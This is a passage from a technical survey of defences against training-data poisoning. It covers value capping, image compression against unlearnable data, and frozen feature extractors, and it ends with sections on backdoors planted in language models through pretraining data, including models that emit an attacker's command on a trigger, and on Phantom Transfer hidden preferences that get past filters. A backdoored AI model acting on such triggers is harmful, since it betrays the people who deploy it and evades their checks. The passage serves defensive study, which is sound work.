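If the chance that a clean value exceeds t falls as 1/t³ and the poison's influence is proportional to the cap, then β is 2 and γ is 1, and the best cap is proportional to the cube root of 1/ε. A defender doesn't know the poisoning rate ε, but the cube root reduces the effect of a wrong guess. Overestimating ε tenfold would make the cap too low by a factor of only about 2.2.

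A defender can set the cap at the feature's highest value in a trusted sample, then lower it in stages, retraining the model and measuring its accuracy each time. It also helps to count how many trusted examples in each class the cap changes. A cap that changes 40% of the spam and none of the legitimate mail is probably removing a useful difference between them.

Taking the logarithm of a count before capping it can make a tight cap unnecessary. The natural logarithm of one plus the count turns 2 into 1.1 and 10,000 into 9.2, which shrinks extreme values while keeping different counts distinct. A cap is still necessary because logarithms have no upper limit.

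### Triggers made of ordinary values

Limits on values can remove a backdoor trigger that depends on an extreme value. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, used such a trigger against two models that classify new rows of a table by referring to labelled rows, without retraining. In 10 of 2,000 labelled rows, they set a few features to ten standard deviations above the average and labelled those rows "benign". The models then classified malicious network traffic as benign 96% to 100% of the time when it contained the trigger. The researchers did not test a cap, and they mention preprocessing that enforces realistic constraints only as future work.

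Rejecting rows with such out-of-range values should stop this particular trigger, but clipping the values might not. Pleiter and colleagues tested backdoors on neural networks for tabular data, using the three most important features as the trigger. When they set each feature to its minimum or maximum, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time in nearly every case, with at most 0.4% of the data poisoned. Clipping an out-of-range trigger to the feature's normal maximum may therefore turn it into another trigger that works.

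The trigger does not need extreme values. Pleiter and colleagues also set the three features to their most common values, after checking that no clean row had the same combination. This attack needed more poison, up to 3% of the data, but in most cases it still succeeded almost every time. Capping each feature separately cannot stop it, because each value is common on its own.

Binning might make such combinations harder to find, though none of these studies tested this. If features are independent and each has five equally full bins, a combination of one bin from each of three features would match 0.8% of clean rows, or 16 rows in 2,000. Most of those rows would have correct labels, which would weaken the trigger. With two bins per feature, an attacker would need to combine ten features to match only about 0.1% of clean rows.

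Features in real tables are not independent, so some combinations of values are much rarer than they would be if the features were independent. A table of loan applicants may contain many people under 20 and many retired people, but no one who is both. Binning would not remove a row with that combination, but a rule that checks age against employment status would.

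## Reducing colour, precision and detail in images

Value reduction for images means removing colour, rounding brightness more coarsely or discarding fine detail. Capping pixel values does little against unlearnable data, because each red, green and blue value already has fixed limits, usually 0 and 255, and typically differs from the original by at most 8.

Most tests of these operations use unlearnable data, so the poisoner is often someone protecting their own pictures and the defender is whoever scraped them.

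### Three ways to simplify an image

Greyscale conversion replaces a pixel's three values with their weighted average, usually 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. A pixel with the values (100, 150, 200) becomes 141. If the owner adds 8 to the red and subtracts 4 from the green, the result is still 141, so the conversion removes the alteration. Adding 8 to all three values raises the grey value by 8, so that alteration remains.

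Bit-depth reduction stores each value in fewer bits. Eight bits allow 256 levels, but two bits allow only four, so all values from 64 to 127 become the same. A change from 100 to 108 therefore disappears, but a change from 124 to 132 crosses into the next level and grows from 8 to 64. If brightness is spread evenly, adding 8 to every value pushes about one in ten over a boundary, so the average increase over many pixels is still about 6.

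JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of patterns, from uniform brightness to fine checks. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, generally using larger steps for finer patterns. A lower quality setting makes all the steps larger.

A simplified version might take two neighbouring pixels and store their average in steps of 2 and their difference in steps of 40. Pixels with values 100 and 104 have an average of 102 and a difference of 4, which rounds to 0, so both become 102. If the owner adds 8 to the first and subtracts 8 from the second, the average is still 102 and the difference still rounds to 0, so both pixels again become 102 and the alteration is lost. If the owner adds 8 to both, the average rises to 110 and the alteration survives.

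Fine patterns in most photographs have strengths near zero, so a small alteration usually rounds back to zero. Brightness values are much more spread out, and some are always close to a rounding boundary. This may be why JPEG worked better than bit-depth reduction against every poison in the study below.

### Twelve poisons on CIFAR-10

In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) tested these operations against 12 published poisons. They applied each poison to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, compressed the images, trained a standard network on them and measured its accuracy on clean test images. They used two bits per value and a very low JPEG quality of 10. The second column shows how far the owner had trained the stand-in model used to design the poison.

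| Poison | Stand-in model | No defence (%) | Greyscale (%) | Two bits (%) | JPEG (%) | Greyscale and JPEG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | – | 94.7 | 92.4 | 88.7 | 85.4 | 83.8 |
| Deep Confuse | Barely trained | 16.3 | 93.1 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 83.1 |
| Neural tangent attack (NTGA) | Barely trained | 42.5 | 74.3 | 62.5 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| Error-minimising noise (EM) | Barely trained | 21.1 | 93.0 | 36.5 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
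| EM designed to resist adversarial training (REM) | Barely trained | 25.4 | 92.8 | 40.8 | 82.3 | 83.0 |
| ShortcutGen | Barely trained | 33.1 | 86.4 | 70.1 | 79.5 | 79.2 |
| TensorClog | Fully trained | 88.7 | 79.8 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 82.4 |
| Hypocritical noise | Fully trained | 71.5 | 61.9 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 82.9 |
| Targeted adversarial noise (TAP) | Fully trained | 8.2 | 9.1 | 46.0 | 83.9 | 81.9 |
| Self-ensemble protection (SEP) | Fully trained | 3.9 | 3.6 | 47.4 | 84.4 | 82.2 |
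| Block patterns (LSP) | None | 19.1 | 82.5 | 66.2 | 83.0 | 79.1 |
| Autoregressive noise | None | 13.3 | 34.0 | 31.5 | 85.2 | 82.8 |
| One altered pixel (OPS) | None | 36.6 | 42.4 | 53.8 | 82.5 | 79.1 |

Compression restored average accuracy to 81.73%, which was 37.97 points above the best earlier preprocessing method. JPEG alone reaches about this level. It also works on autoregressive noise, which orthogonal projection could not remove. Adversarial training did about as well on most poisons but took seven times as long. It again failed on the single-pixel poison.

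JPEG itself causes most of the accuracy loss that remains. It lowers accuracy on clean images to 85.4%, and accuracy with ten of the twelve poisons is within four points of that figure. TensorClog barely works at this strength, so every form of compression gives lower accuracy than leaving the images alone.

Liu, Zhao and Larson also checked that compression was removing the alteration the network had learned. A network trained on EM noise correctly classified 99.9% of test images containing the same kind of noise. Compressing those images reduced its accuracy to 11.9%, close to chance for ten classes.

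### Why the type of poison matters

Neural networks tend to learn smooth, large-scale patterns first and fine detail later. Noise designed against a barely trained model is therefore smooth. In these poisons it also differs strongly between colours, so converting the images to greyscale removes much of it. Noise designed against a fully trained model is fine-grained, so JPEG compression works better than greyscale. To test this explanation, Liu, Zhao and Larson generated noise against a model at several stages between the first and the 60th round of training. The noise became finer as the model's training progressed.

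The three poisons made without a stand-in model also partly fit this explanation. Autoregressive noise and the single pixel are fine-grained, and JPEG is by far the best operation against them. The block patterns are smooth, and greyscale works almost as well as JPEG against them.

A scraper has to know or guess the type of poison to choose the best operation. Greyscale brings accuracy on EM noise to 93.0%, compared with 81.5% for JPEG, but greyscale leaves accuracy on SEP at 3.6%. Across the 12 poisons, choosing the best operation each time gives an average accuracy of 85.8%, compared with 82.0% for always using JPEG and 62.7% for always using greyscale, so JPEG is the safest guess. A scraper with a trusted sample of clean images can train one model with each operation and keep the one that does best on the sample.

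The best JPEG quality also depends on the poison. Raising it from 10 to 30 improved accuracy from 84.4% to 87.6% on SEP and from 85.2% to 89.2% on autoregressive noise, because JPEG still removed the poison but kept more of the picture. The same change lowered accuracy on the block patterns from 78.7% to 42.1% (the 78.7% differs from the table because it comes from a separate comparison). *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) criticises quality 10 for degrading images heavily, and reports better results at a similar level of degradation from a neural network that compresses and rebuilds the images.

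Scrapers should usually compress only the training images. When Liu, Zhao and Larson also applied JPEG to the test images, accuracy after clean training fell from 85.4% to 79.6%.

### More classes and larger images

The next table gives their results on CIFAR-100 and on 100 classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. All figures are percentages, and dashes mark missing or unusable results.

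| Poison | CIFAR-100, no defence | CIFAR-100, greyscale | CIFAR-100, JPEG | ImageNet, no defence | ImageNet, greyscale | ImageNet, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 71.8 | 57.8 | 62.0 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| EM | 7.3 | 67.5 | 56.0 | 31.5 | 49.8 | 49.9 |
| REM | 9.4 | 57.3 | 55.8 | 11.1 | 44.7 | 18.2 |
| TensorClog | 57.5 | 47.9 | 58.9 | – | – | – |
| TAP | 9.0 | 8.8 | – | 24.6 | 24.3 | 44.7 |
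| SEP | 3.2 | 2.1 | 58.2 | – | – | – |
| Block patterns | 3.1 | 44.6 | 53.5 | 26.3 | 31.4 | 30.8 |
| Autoregressive noise | 3.0 | 25.0 | 57.9 | – | – | – |
| One altered pixel | 23.8 | 32.6 | 54.9 | – | – | – |

(The paper prints 83.8% for JPEG against TAP on CIFAR-100. This is almost certainly a mistake, because even clean training reaches only 77.4%.)

JPEG compression lowers clean accuracy by 9 points on CIFAR-10 and by 20 on CIFAR-100, where the network has to distinguish many similar classes from equally small pictures. On ImageNet it lowers accuracy by only 4 points. A likely reason is that an 8 × 8 block covers a sixteenth of a CIFAR image but a tiny part of a large photograph, so less of the photograph's content depends on detail within a block.

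Compression also removes less of the poison on ImageNet. Neither operation helps much against the block patterns, and JPEG hardly helps against REM. In smaller tests with two ImageNet classes, greyscale raised accuracy from 71% to 83% against NTGA and from 65% to 85% against Deep Confuse.

### Poisons designed to survive compression

An owner who expects compression can account for it when designing the noise. Liu, Zhao and Larson did this for EM by simulating greyscale conversion, JPEG compression or both while generating the noise. In the last row, the limit on the alteration is 16 levels, twice the usual 8.

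| EM noise on CIFAR-10 | No defence (%) | Greyscale (%) | JPEG (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.1 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Adapted to greyscale | 17.8 | 16.6 | 76.7 | 74.2 |
| Adapted to JPEG | 17.1 | 89.2 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| Adapted to both | 48.9 | 46.3 | 69.5 | 66.3 |
| Adapted to both, limit of 16 | 19.7 | 22.7 | 28.9 | 30.5 |

They conclude that adaptive poisons are not an ideal answer to compression. This is reasonable at the usual noise limit. Adapting to greyscale worked, but adapting to JPEG did not, and adapting to both made the poison much weaker against a scraper who used no compression. Their attempt to adapt the block patterns destroyed the poison, and accuracy without a defence rose to 93.0%. But at the higher limit, noise adapted to both operations kept accuracy at or below 30.5% whatever the scraper did. The alteration may be easier to see, but an owner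 might accept that.

An owner can also blur the images instead of adding noise. Convolution-based unlearnable data (CUDA) uses a slightly different blur for each class, so the network learns to recognise the blur. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, note that nobody had yet shown whether JPEG could defeat this poison. They combined two simpler operations:

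1. Sharpen the image by exaggerating the difference between each pixel and its neighbours. One of their filters multiplies a pixel by 2.5 and subtracts 0.375 times each of its four neighbours. A pixel of 120 surrounded by pixels of 100 becomes 150.
2. Remove the finest patterns from the whole image at once, not block by block as JPEG does.

They also varied the sharpening at random from image to image, to break the link between blur and class.

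| Treatment of CUDA images | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | 100 ImageNet classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 17.3 | 2.7 |
| Random sharpening | 29.0 | 27.3 | 6.3 |
| Frequency filtering | 37.5 | 21.1 | 40.8 |
| Fixed sharpening and filtering | 72.6 | 50.9 | 42.6 |
| Random sharpening and filtering | 78.5 | 53.3 | 43.1 |
| Clean images, no treatment | 94.3 | 74.4 | 81.8 |

On CIFAR-10, neither operation restores much accuracy alone, but together they restore most of it. On ImageNet, filtering accounts for nearly all of the recovery, and accuracy remains at about half its clean level. The drawback of CUDA's resistance is that its blur is visible. Its alterations are at least 3.8 times as large as those of the other poisons Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), Liu, Chen and Zhang tested a version of CUDA limited to 8 levels. It left accuracy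 at 87.5%, so it gave almost no protection.

Liu, Chen and Zhang also propose a new poison designed with a simple linear classifier. Generating it for CIFAR-10 takes 41 seconds, compared with 15 hours for REM. Converting the images to greyscale no longer helps the scraper, as accuracy is only 17.0%. Heavy JPEG compression still helps, restoring accuracy to 76.7% at quality 10, compared with 50.9% at quality 50.

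Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, built a poison that is harder to compress away. While generating the noise, they repeatedly delete a random range of patterns, from coarse to fine, and require the rest to keep working as poison. The noise therefore cannot depend on fine detail alone. They tested it with JPEG and an additional filter that removes fine detail:

| Images | Quality 10 (%) | Quality 50 (%) | Quality 90 (%) |
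|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.2 | 86.1 | 87.9 |
| EM | 81.9 | 69.1 | 25.5 |
| Block patterns | 82.0 | 76.6 | 57.5 |
| FUSE | 54.6 | 25.4 | 11.0 |

Even quality 10 leaves a 28-point gap between FUSE and clean images. FUSE protects images much better than the older poisons do, but a scraper can still train a partly useful model. FUSE also had little effect on the pretrained model CLIP, lowering its accuracy from 90.5% to 86.2%.

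*DiffUE* (2026) reports even lower accuracy after JPEG, 17.2% on CIFAR-10 and 4.1% on ImageNet. But the compression was probably mild, because accuracy with EM was only 45.2% in the same CIFAR-10 test. In the 2023 study, accuracy with EM was about that level at quality 70 and 81.5% at quality 10.

*Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) found that JPEG compression at quality 75 raised accuracy on four kinds of poison by 38% on average. Including a simulated JPEG step in the design of the paper's own poison made that poison substantially more resistant to compression. Adapting poison to JPEG can therefore help, even though JPEG-adapted EM noise failed in 2023.

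Image classification accuracy also only partly shows whether data is unlearnable. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) trained models to do several tasks at once, including dividing a scene into regions. Existing poisons did very little harm to these models, so someone scraping images for a task other than classification may not need compression.

### Protecting pictures from image generators

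Owners also alter their pictures to stop others from teaching an image generator to imitate them. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, studied a method that teaches the generator Stable Diffusion a new "word" for an object from a few pictures of it. They used another neural network to score how closely the generated images resembled clean pictures of the object. Training on clean pictures gave a score of 0.46, while training on poisoned ones gave an average of 0.21 across six poisons.

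JPEG compression at quality 25 raised the average to 0.37 and barely affected clean pictures, which scored 0.45. Before compression, the poison had changed most pixel values by close to the maximum allowed, up or down. Afterwards, the differences from the clean picture looked more like random errors.

Styborski and colleagues added two further steps. The generator learns by removing random noise from pictures, and the poison acts mostly when there is little noise, so they trained the generator only on heavily noised pictures. They also ignored errors outside the outline of the object, because the poison draws the generator's attention to the background. With all three steps, the average score after training on poisoned pictures was 0.46, the same as after ordinary training on clean ones.

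JPEG has since become a routine test for this kind of protection. *I2V-DETACH* (2026), which protects pictures against video generators, tests against JPEG. *DP^2-VL* (2026), which protects private photos against models that combine images and text, found that some of the protection survived JPEG, but that cleaning the photos with an image generator weakened the protection more.

### A few hostile images and backdoors

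The results above do not carry over directly to an outsider who slips a few hostile images into someone else's dataset. Unlearnable data works only if the owner alters nearly all the images, because the model can still learn from the clean ones. When EM altered 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy without any defence was still 86.6%. Greyscale raised it to 91.0%, but JPEG lowered it to 84.9%. Liu, Chen and Zhang found that training on only the clean 40% of a dataset gave 88.6%, and that adding the other 60%, all poisoned, made almost no difference.

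Altering every image in a class concentrates the damage in that class. When EM altered every car in the training set, the model recognised only 0.1% of cars in the test set. JPEG raised this to 94.3% and greyscale to 48.6%. Overall accuracy would fall by at most ten points, which is another reason to compare error rates by class.

Targeted attacks and backdoors need far fewer poisoned images. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) compared JPEG with other defences against three such attacks on CIFAR-10. The first two poisoned 1% of the training data, and the third attacked a pretrained model during further training.

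| Attack | Success, no defence (%) | Success with JPEG (%) | Accuracy, no defence (%) | Accuracy with JPEG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching (targeted) | 44.0 | 0 | 94.8 | 90.0 |
| Narcissus (backdoor) | 44.0 | 1.8 | 94.9 | 92.9 |
| Bullseye polytope (targeted) | 46.0 | 0 | 89.8 | 90.4 |

JPEG compression stopped nearly all of these attacks while lowering accuracy by up to five points. But all three attacks depend on faint changes to the images, and none was designed to survive compression.

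The pattern of a backdoor trigger matters just as much. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a trigger made of alternating light and dark pixels. JPEG compression at qualities from 50 to 85 kept its success rate below 1% on CIFAR-10, but a version with larger squares survived the milder settings. Li, Chen and Chen (*Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, 2026) found that many invisible triggers weaken sharply when everyone's images go through the same compression, though triggers that slightly warp the image survive better. Attackers who compress the poisoned images themselves can restore much of the attack's success by choosing which parts keep their detail.

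Compression does even less against a trigger that people can see. *FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs as its trigger. Even when all the training images were JPEG-compressed, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on every model tested, because a glowing patch of ink doesn't depend on fine detail. The white square that Khan and Abusaqer stamped on handwritten digits would probably survive compression for the same reason.

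## Data without a fixed list of features, from pretrained image features to language-model text

A network that learns from pixels or words builds its own features during training, so a defender has no fixed list to shorten. Deleting some pixels does little, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Poisoned examples can change both what the features measure and which ones the model relies on.

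One substitute for a fixed list of features is to take features from a network already trained on trusted data, and to train only a small classifier on the suspect data.

### Freezing a trusted network

Most layers of an image network turn the pixels into a list of numbers, and the last layer is a linear classifier that works on those numbers. ResNet-18, a common network with 18 layers, turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 512 numbers. A defender can use it as follows:

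1. Take a network trained on trusted data and remove its last layer. What remains is called a feature extractor.
2. Freeze the extractor, so that later training cannot change it.
3. Run every suspect image through it and record the 512 outputs.
4. Train a linear classifier on these outputs.

Poison can now affect only the small classifier, which for two classes has 513 adjustable numbers instead of about 11 million. The features are also fixed before the attacker's data arrives, like a list an expert wrote in advance.

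Suya and colleagues tested how much the quality of the extractor matters. They trained LeNet, a small, older network, and versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, stopping the ResNet-18 versions after different lengths of training. They then trained a linear classifier on each extractor's features to tell trucks from ships, and poisoned the classifier's training data. The attacker could choose any feature values between the lowest and highest that clean images produced. A defender with a small clean sample could enforce the same limits.

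Features from the deeper network, which was trained for longer, separated the classes better, and poisoning then added less error. The added error had a correlation of −0.98 with each of the two separability ratios (Sep/SD and Sep/Size). Better-separated classes are also easier to classify without an attack, so here protection and accuracy can improve together.

These extractors had already seen the trucks and ships during their own training, which is rarely true in practice. When Suya and colleagues removed both classes from the extractors' training data, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size, but longer training was still associated with less damage. They tested only a few extractors, so the exact correlations mean little. They also warn that a defender should check each extractor's clean error, because features that resist poison are no use if they suit the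 task badly.

### How much damage real images can do

An attacker normally has to submit images and cannot set the feature values directly. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, measured how much protection this gives. They used two extractors trained without labels, one on CIFAR-10 images and a larger one on ImageNet. The table shows how many points of accuracy a CIFAR-10 classifier lost at a poisoning rate of 3%.

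| What the attacker can submit | CIFAR-10 extractor | ImageNet extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Any feature values | 36.6 | 43.0 |
| Images with any pixel values | 29.5 | 39.4 |
| Normal-looking images, optimised directly | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Normal-looking images, matched to harmful feature values | 6.3 | 7.2 |

The first row is far worse than the last two because the attacker could rarely find a normal-looking image that produced the harmful feature values. The images in the second row looked like noise and had pixel values up to hundreds of times larger than normal, so a simple range check would catch them.

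The 7.2-point loss in the last row also depends on a range check. Lu and colleagues removed about 12% of those poisoned images because their pixel values were abnormally large. Before the removal, the loss was 21.5 points. Freezing the extractor therefore works best when pixel values are also limited.

Freezing also makes unlearnable data less effective. The next table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images for a network trained in three ways, with error-minimising noise designed for each training method.

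| Training method | Clean training images (%) | Altered training images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 94.4 | 18.9 |
| Starting from the ImageNet extractor, all layers trainable | 95.1 | 66.1 |
| ImageNet extractor frozen | 93.0 | 85.2 |

Here freezing costs about two points of clean accuracy compared with letting every layer train. With the CIFAR-10 extractor it costs 5.5 points.

The ImageNet extractor was more accurate than the CIFAR-10 one without poison (93.0% against 89.7%), but it lost more accuracy to every attack in the first table. This may be partly because it produces 2,048 features instead of 512. Its accuracy under attack was still higher, at 85.8% against 83.4% in the last row. A third extractor, a vision transformer, reached 98.9% without poison and about 92.6% with it. A better extractor may therefore give the defender higher accuracy under attack even when it loses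 more to poison.

### When the extractor does not suit the task

An extractor trained on everyday photographs may not measure what matters in a medical scan. Lu and colleagues also tried the ImageNet extractor on CIFAR-100 and on PatchCamelyon, where the task is to detect cancer in microscope images of lymph node tissue. They again used 3% poison and removed images with abnormal pixel values after matching.

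| Task | Clean accuracy (%) | Lost to direct optimisation (points) | Lost to feature matching (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.9 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| PatchCamelyon | 79.1 | 11.0 | 15.3 |

PatchCamelyon has only two classes, so guessing would score about 50%, and the stronger attack removed roughly half of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Lu (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, concludes that drastic domain shifts can make models much more vulnerable. That is plausible, but the PatchCamelyon classifier also had just 5,000 training images, a tenth as many as the others, and small training sets may be easier to poison. CIFAR-100 was nearly as hard a task as PatchCamelyon, yet accuracy fell no more on it than on CIFAR-10, which suggests that difficulty alone is not the cause.

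A defender in this position can look for an extractor trained on similar images, or compare several on a trusted sample from the real task.

### When the extractor is itself poisoned

All of this assumes a clean extractor. Suppose a poisoned one gives every image with a certain sticker nearly the same 512 numbers as a ship. A classifier trained on clean, correctly labelled images will then classify those images as ships. Inspecting the new training data cannot reveal the problem, because the poison is in the extractor. Many popular extractors were trained on web data that nobody checked, so a defender who treats one as trusted may be relying only on its supplier.

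In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the equivalent for language models. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Poison made up 0.1% of this text. They then trained the models further, on clean data only, to carry out computer tasks by typing commands.

The backdoor survived the clean training, even though that training could change every layer, unlike training on top of a frozen extractor. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Standard tests would not expose the backdoor, since poisoned models of the largest size averaged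 58.5% on them after the first stage of training, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one.

### How many texts a language model could receive

The permitted region for text is enormous. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L texts of length L. With 200,000 tokens, there are about 10^5,301 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Cutting the vocabulary to 20,000 still leaves about 10^4,301. Even 20-token sentences from the smaller vocabulary have about 10^86 possibilities, more than the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

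Dropping a word also limits an attacker less than it did in the spam filter, because the model can often build the word from shorter tokens, and the attacker can use a synonym or describe the same thing in a sentence. Reducing text therefore means removing kinds of text an attack might depend on. The last column of the table below lists the abilities each method would probably weaken.

| Reduction | What it removes | What it threatens |
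|---|---|---|
| Filtering rare strings | Invented keywords and runs of gibberish | Code, chemical names, unusual surnames, languages with little text online |
| Normalising characters | Invisible characters, look-alike letters, odd punctuation | Mathematical notation, some scripts, spotting look-alike letters in fraudulent messages |
| Paraphrasing | Exact wording and much of the layout | Quotations, poetry, dialect, legal wording, working code |
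| Restricting formats | Documents with a suspicious layout, such as imitation conversations | Dialogue and any other use of the excluded format |
| Restricting sources | Text from sites that anyone can edit | Recent events, informal language, minority interests |

### What each reduction misses

Filtering out rare strings would have missed the more successful trigger in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. That trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain, and it succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, while a string of unusual punctuation succeeded on 10.5%. The two tests used different kinds of prompts, so the comparison is not exact.

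Normalising characters may only turn the attacker's string into another string, which the model can still learn as a trigger if the same conversion runs during training and in later use. Normalising helps when it makes the trigger identical to something common in clean text, because the clean examples then contradict the poisoned ones.

In most of the comparisons by Hu and colleagues, poison written as ordinary prose worked better than poison laid out like a conversation. A format filter that discards only text with a conversational layout would miss the prose version.

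Restricting sources is more promising because it limits who can submit text at all, but reputable sites also carry text written by their users. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers posted a comment on a blog and found that text-extraction software kept it. A list of approved sites would therefore also have to exclude comment sections.

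The same researchers tested paraphrasing by splitting poisoned documents into passages of at most 225 words and having a language model rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia. This removed nearly all the highly artificial strings, but a question-and-answer layout survived in 34.3% of documents and false claims in fluent prose survived in 65.3%. The false claims would be expected to survive because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

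The paraphrasing model can also introduce poison. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used a model with a preference for dolphins to paraphrase sentences unrelated to them. Training a second model on these paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points. The rise was still 18.1 points when the original sentences were hostile to dolphins and the paraphrases kept that meaning. Paraphrases of the hostile sentences by a neutral model had no significant effect. A defender therefore needs a trustworthy paraphrasing model, just as a defender who freezes an extractor needs a clean one.

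*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes a stricter method that also grounds the rewriting in text known to be safe. Earlier methods gave the rewriting model only the suspect text and a fixed instruction, so separating harmless content from harmful depended on what the model had already learned. The new method resembles projecting data onto trusted directions and probably has a similar drawback, since it may also remove unusual but legitimate content.

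### The 250-document study

In the 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training text or a fixed number of documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and double the amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

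The trigger was a short made-up keyword. Each poisoned document started with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the keyword and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the keyword and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the keyword meant the text was noticeably damaged.

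The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, it made a model comply with harmful requests it had learned to refuse. In the second test, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

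A defender therefore cannot rely on clean data to dilute the poison, but filtering can still force the attacker to publish more documents. If 250 poisoned documents have to get through and a filter catches a share q of those published, the attacker has to publish 250 / (1 − q). That is 625 documents if the filter catches 60%, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. This poison should be easy to catch because it consists of an invented keyword and gibberish, which rare-string filters and paraphrasing remove.

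The study is also limited to simple behaviours and to models of up to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. Anthropic notes that earlier work found more complex behaviours harder to plant, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training set. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

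The later work by Hu and colleagues shows that some backdoors do survive it. Their main experiments used far more poison, about 100 million tokens, but their largest model still produced the attacker's command in some cases when poison was only 0.0005% of the text. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in 250 documents.

### Phantom Transfer

The gibberish documents were easy to spot, but in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a poison with no obvious string, claim or format to remove. They told one model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while writing short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed detectable sympathy for it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise, with answers such as "59°" for a temperature conversion. Other models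 trained on it, including models from different developers, still came to favour the target.

To measure this, Draganov and colleagues asked each trained model 50 versions of a question about its favourite person, country or the like. After training on clean answers, the models almost never named the target. The table shows how often two models named it after training on poisoned answers. The first column for each model shows a control, where the researchers removed a random 10% of the examples. For the second, they removed examples flagged by another model that knew the target and how the attack worked.

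| Target | GPT-4.1, control (%) | GPT-4.1, filtered (%) | GPT-4.1, paraphrased (%) | GPT-4.1 Mini, control (%) | GPT-4.1 Mini, filtered (%) | GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 | 66 | 46 | 32 |
| Ronald Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 | 78 | 68 | 24 |
| Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 | 59 | 55 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 | 36 | 32 | 52 |

Filtering barely helped. The informed filter flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, while a less informed version flagged 7.8% of clean ones, so a flag was hardly evidence of poison. Filtering worked much better against an older backdoor that relied on an invented keyword, where a word-frequency filter and a model-based one each caught every poisoned example.

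Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from both filtering and paraphrasing marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing. It lowered the average across the eight cases from 58% to 36%, and for Reagan on the smaller model from 78% to 24%. But it did not reliably remove the preference, and in one case the preference grew. Five other defences also left most of the attacks working. One of them, a classifier, stopped only the attack that promoted Stalin, even though it was trained on real examples of the poison, which no ordinary defender would have.

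This attack needs far more control over the data than the 250-document one. In the main experiments, the researchers poisoned every training example. When they mixed in clean examples, success depended on the share of poison. For instance, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The two attacks probably differ because clean text hardly ever contains an invented keyword, so it doesn't counteract a backdoor, whereas every clean answer counteracts a general preference. Phantom Transfer therefore threatens someone who buys or downloads a whole dataset of answers more than someone who collects text from millions of websites.

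The effect also depended on how open-ended the requests were. Training on 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended requests, such as telling a story, made a model name the target more than half the time. With the same number of answers to moderately open-ended requests, it did so less than 20% of the time. A defender could therefore keep only requests with few reasonable answers, which leaves the poisoned model less freedom in its wording. A model trained only on those requests would get less practice at stories, advice and explanation.

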